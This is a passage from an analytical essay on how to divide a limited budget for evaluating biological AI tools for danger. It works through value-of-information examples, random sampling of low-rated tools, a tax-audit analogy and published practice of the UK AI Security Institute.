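The better advice depends on how often a Red tool would prove dangerous, which the colour rating doesn't specify. If nine in ten Red tools are dangerous, testing one is worth 3 and the government should go straight to safeguards. If only half are, the test is worth 15 and Zakaria's advice is sound. Survey organisers could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking each rater for a probability as well as a colour.

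They should also keep each rater's individual answer. Suppose one expert gives a tool a 5% chance of being dangerous and another, equally credible, gives it 55%. The test is worth 3.5 by the first expert's estimate and 13.5 by the second's. But a government that trusts both equally has to use the average, 30%, at which the test is worth 21. Strong disagreement can therefore be a reason to test a tool even when neither expert would make it a priority.

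Another danger is that testing becomes a substitute for action. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, observe that researchers have done significant work on evaluating AI models for biological risk, while practical steps to reduce the risk remain underdeveloped. Even an alarming result may change nothing if nobody has a safeguard ready, in which case the test was worthless.

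### When testing a top-rated tool still pays

The simple example has only one safeguard, but a real government would have several. Suppose a lighter one, such as the tiered access and user verification that NTI recommends, costs 10 and is enough for half of all dangerous tools but useless for the rest. For a tool with a 90% chance of being dangerous, a government without a test would still choose the full restriction at 30, because the lighter safeguard would leave a 45% chance of the full harm. A test that identified which safeguard, if any, the tool needed would reduce the expected cost to 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 30, or 18. The test would therefore be worth 12, compared with 3 when the full restriction is the only safeguard.

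The government often cannot impose a restriction, because the developer is in another country or no law applies. Suppose the developer of the same tool has a 40% chance of restricting it based on a rating alone, and an 80% chance if a test shows that it is dangerous. The expected loss without a test is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 90 = 66. With a test, it is 0.9 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) = 39.6. The test is therefore worth about 26, more than any in the table, even though the government was already nearly sure that the tool was dangerous. This reason for testing applies to much of the index's Red list, because the finalists come from 24 countries.

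A top-rated tool can also be the best one to use when developing a test for a whole category. If the test finds nothing in a tool that almost certainly has the capability, the test is probably at fault. If test designers start with a doubtful tool, they can't tell whether the tool is harmless or the test is bad.

### Testing some Green tools at random

Under the simple rule, a team would not test a Green tool with a 5% chance of being dangerous, because the test costs 5 and is worth only 3.5. But the 5% comes from the raters whose judgement needs checking. If the team tests only tools rated high-risk, it will find some that the raters wrongly flagged, but it won't find the dangerous tools they missed.

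The Global Risk Index rated 29 tools Green. Suppose a team draws 10 of them at random, tests them perfectly and finds nothing dangerous. There could still be dangerous tools among the other 19. If six of the 29 were dangerous, the chance that the draw missed all six would be:

19/29 × 18/28 × 17/27 × 16/26 × 15/25 × 14/24 = 5.7%

For seven dangerous tools, the calculation has one more factor, 13/23, which lowers the chance of finding none of them in ten random tests to 3.2%. At 95% confidence, the team can rule out seven dangerous tools but not six, which would be a fifth of the group. To lower that limit from six to two, it would have to test 18 of the 29. The calculation requires a random draw, so a team that picked the ten tools that were easiest to run could not use it.

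Ten clean results are only weak evidence that the remaining Green tools are safe, but a single dangerous tool should raise the team's estimate of the risk considerably. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the raters did well and only 1% of Green tools are dangerous, and a 20% chance that they did badly and 21% are, which still averages 5%. Counting only what each test reveals about its own tool, ten tests have an expected net loss of 10 × 1.5 = 15 units. But there is about a 26% chance that they find at least one dangerous tool. If they do, the estimate for each remaining Green tool rises to about 15%, and testing all 19 has an expected net benefit of about 105 units. Multiplied by the 26% chance, this adds about 27 units to the expected value of the random sample, giving it a net benefit of about 12 units, provided that the team can pay for the follow-up tests.

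Tax authorities have used this approach for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service chooses most audits by risk but also audits about 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train the model used to choose the other audits. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and there is pressure to reduce them.

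Henderson and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing 600 audits a year from more than 10,000 returns, using records from 2006 to 2014.

| How the audits were chosen | Unreported tax found | Average error in the estimate for all taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly highest risk, with about a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| A lottery weighted towards high risk | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
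| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error by more than half. It also reduced revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. In the weighted lottery, every return had a known chance of selection, and the researchers gave more weight to results from returns that were less likely to be selected. A testing team could do the same. If each Green tool has a 10 in 29 chance of selection, the team would count each dangerous one it finds as 2.9 when estimating the total number of dangerous tools.

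The lottery's average error was small, but single estimates typically missed by around 31%, even with 600 audits a year. Ten tests of biological tools would give a much rougher figure. They could show that a survey had gone badly wrong, but not measure its error rate precisely.

Random checks cost very little when the test is automatic. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies how to assign language models to tasks within a budget. On one benchmark, assignments based on the raw usage log reached a quality of 0.480, compared with 0.526 for those based on the best information. A randomised re-evaluation cost about $2.39. Testing only the general-purpose models that look worrying is therefore hard to justify.

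### Tests that are slow or sometimes wrong

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one catches 80% of dangerous tools and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. For the tool with a 30% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost with this test is 0.3 × (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.7 × 0.1 × 30, or 15.3. The test is worth 14.7, which is still nearly three times its price.

The imperfect test is worth nothing for the other two tools. If it flags the tool with a 5% probability of danger, that probability rises only to just under 30%, and leaving the tool open still costs slightly less than restricting it. If it clears the tool with a 90% probability, the probability falls only to 67%, and the government would restrict the tool anyway. At a price of 5, the imperfect test is worth buying only when the probability of danger is between about 14% and 54%, a much narrower range than for a perfect test. Random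 checks are also less reassuring with an imperfect test, because after ten clean results from Green tools, up to eight of the 29 could still be dangerous, instead of up to six.

A quick, imperfect test can be better than a slow, accurate one. EPA compared a new chemical assessment, which uses a five-day animal study of gene activity, with the traditional one, which uses a two-year rodent study. The new assessment takes less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory, while the traditional one can take several years. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports that the new assessment was preferable in most scenarios, even though it is presumably less certain. EPA was judging its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but it published the framework and submitted the study to its Board of Scientific Counselors.

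In one scenario, EPA (2023) estimated that removing all uncertainty about a chemical's toxicity would be worth $154 billion over 20 years. The quick assessment would provide $133 billion of that value, or 86%, if its results arrived without delay.

Some teams will not be able to express harm in dollars. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) offers them a simpler measure. It divides the cost of a test by the number of years in which the result supports a decision, weighting each year by the chance that the decision is correct and discounting later years. In the paper's example, a test costs $5 million, takes ten years and leads to the right decision 90% of the time. Over a 20-year period with a 3% discount rate, it costs $0.85 million per year of correct decisions. By the same calculation, a one-year test that costs $1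 million and is right only 70% of the time costs about $0.10 million per year of correct decisions.

Using five hypothetical methods, Price and colleagues found that making a test five times cheaper or faster could matter more than making it five times less uncertain. Reducing uncertainty mattered about as much when the decision depended on small differences in risk. However, the measure counts all wrong decisions equally, even though a missed dangerous tool may do far more damage than a needless restriction.

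Speed probably matters even more for biological AI tools, because better ones soon replace them. Suppose a tool matters for 18 months and its costs are spread evenly over that time. A perfect test of the tool at 30% is worth 21 if the result is immediate, 14 if it takes six months and 7 if it takes a year.

### Tests that serve many tools and tests that create hazards

Suppose a test costs 40 to build and 2 to run on each tool. Building it for a single tool at 30% would be a mistake, because the total cost is 42 and the result is worth only 21. Testing three such tools would cost 46 for results worth 63, and testing eight would cost 56 for results worth 168. A team should therefore add up the value across a category before comparing it with the cost of building the test. A category of moderately worrying tools may deserve a test before a single alarming tool does.

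Once the test exists, only the running cost matters, and at 2 per tool, even the tools at 5% and 90% are worth testing. This is another reason to keep the unselected tools in a catalogue, since a team may be able to test them cheaply later.

A hazardous test needs a further subtraction. GovAI draws a useful distinction here. Red-teamers usually try to find out whether a chatbot can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, whereas testers of a biological tool may have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has. The net benefit then becomes:

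net benefit = value of the test − its price − (probability that it causes harm × cost of that harm)

For the tool at 30%, a perfect test is worth 16 more than its price. If an accident or leak from the test would cost 1,000, the test is worth running only if the chance of causing one is below 1.6%. At 1%, its net benefit is 6. A harmless stand-in with the error rates in the earlier example has a net benefit of 9.7, so it is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

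These figures are easy to manipulate. People who want to run a test will tend to give a low estimate of its hazard, so somebody outside the testing team should make that estimate. Unlike the other harms, a leak cannot be undone by restricting the tool afterwards.

### Keeping money for new tools

A team that commits its whole budget in January can't test an alarming tool that comes out in June. Suppose about three new tools worth testing appear in an average year, at random times. Testing each has a net benefit of 16, while the best remaining test of an existing tool has a net benefit of 2.5. Holding back money for one more test makes sense if the chance of needing it is more than 2.5/16, or about 16%. The chance that at least five such tools appear is 18%, and the chance of at least six is 8%, so the team should keep enough for five tests.

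In a hypothetical example, a team can afford 30 tests at 5 units each, and the Global Risk Index lists 57 tools. The team estimates the chance that a tool is dangerous at 75% for Red tools, 30% for Amber and 5% for Green. It would test all 15 Amber tools and 10 randomly chosen Green ones, and keep five tests for new tools. It would put safeguards on the Red tools first, because at 75% testing one has a net benefit of only 2.5 units, unless the result would help to choose a safeguard or persuade a developer. If few new tools appeared, the team could use the remaining tests on Red ones.

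It might also need the reserve to retest old tools. When a much better AI agent comes out, some Green ratings may no longer hold, and retesting a few tools rated Green could be more useful than testing a new one.

### Choosing by compute, developer or chance

Choosing tools by training compute would take less of experts' time than a survey, but it could miss hazardous tools. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data if training used more than 10²³ operations. GovAI counted only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed that figure and thought the rule might apply to just one. AlphaFold 2 was far below it, with about 3 × 10²¹ operations according to Smith and colleagues. A lower threshold would include more tools but would still miss a small model trained on unusually hazardous data. A developer might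 also avoid such a rule by mixing in enough data of other kinds.

The best argument for using compute is that the developer knows the figure before there is a paper for experts to read. Officials can also apply the same rule to everyone without convening a panel. GovAI notes that compute predicts the abilities of language models well, so it is a reasonable way to choose general-purpose models for biological tests, though it works poorly for specialised tools.

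Selection by developer suits frontier models, because a government can agree on access with each of the few companies that build them. It can then test a model before release, when the result can still affect what the company does. But for biological tools, a list of well-known laboratories would leave out newcomers. In biology, this method may work best for choosing among tools with similar ratings, starting with those whose developers have agreed to act on the results.

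Testing tools picked at random finds the fewest dangerous ones per test. In the tax simulation, random audits found less than a third as much money as targeted ones. But only a random sample can show what the other methods overlook, and a team can draw one without knowing anything about the tools. For a completely new category, where experts have no basis for a rating, a random sample may be as good as any other choice.

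A survey is most useful when there are many dissimilar tools and their papers describe what they can do. Experts can then distinguish between two tools that used the same compute and came from the same university. For biological AI tools, a survey should usually decide how most of the testing budget is spent. Evaluators can use compute and developer to flag models that may need testing before they have a paper, and can test randomly chosen tools to check the experts' ratings.

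### What evaluators have published

No AI evaluator or funder appears to have published a formula for dividing tests among tools, or the share of its budget that each kind of tool receives. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, has come closest (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It acknowledged that it could not evaluate every released model. It selected models by the estimated risk that they had harmful capabilities, using inputs such as training compute and expected accessibility, and planned to develop more rigorous estimates.

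Those two inputs roughly match the two ratings in the Global Risk Index, with compute as a proxy for capability. The institute did not explain how it weighed the inputs. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists three considerations for choosing research areas: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on solutions. Most ratings of danger leave out the third, but it matters for a budget because a government team adds little by running a test that a company would have run anyway, and more by running one that requires classified knowledge.

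Within an area, the institute works in stages. For cybersecurity, it has built more than 80 automated evaluations, which it can run quickly before a model's release. Experts then spend longer probing the model, because the automated tests often understate its capabilities. The agenda describes this work in some detail but leaves out the institute's work on dual-use science, the area closest to biological tools.

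In a post about its first period of work, the AI Security Institute mentioned published results for four large language models and several pre-release tests, which gives some idea of how scarce tests were. Anyone choosing so few models from a long list has to set priorities, even if only informally. The institute could publish how many tests it gives to each risk area and how many it assigns at random, without telling developers what the tests contain.
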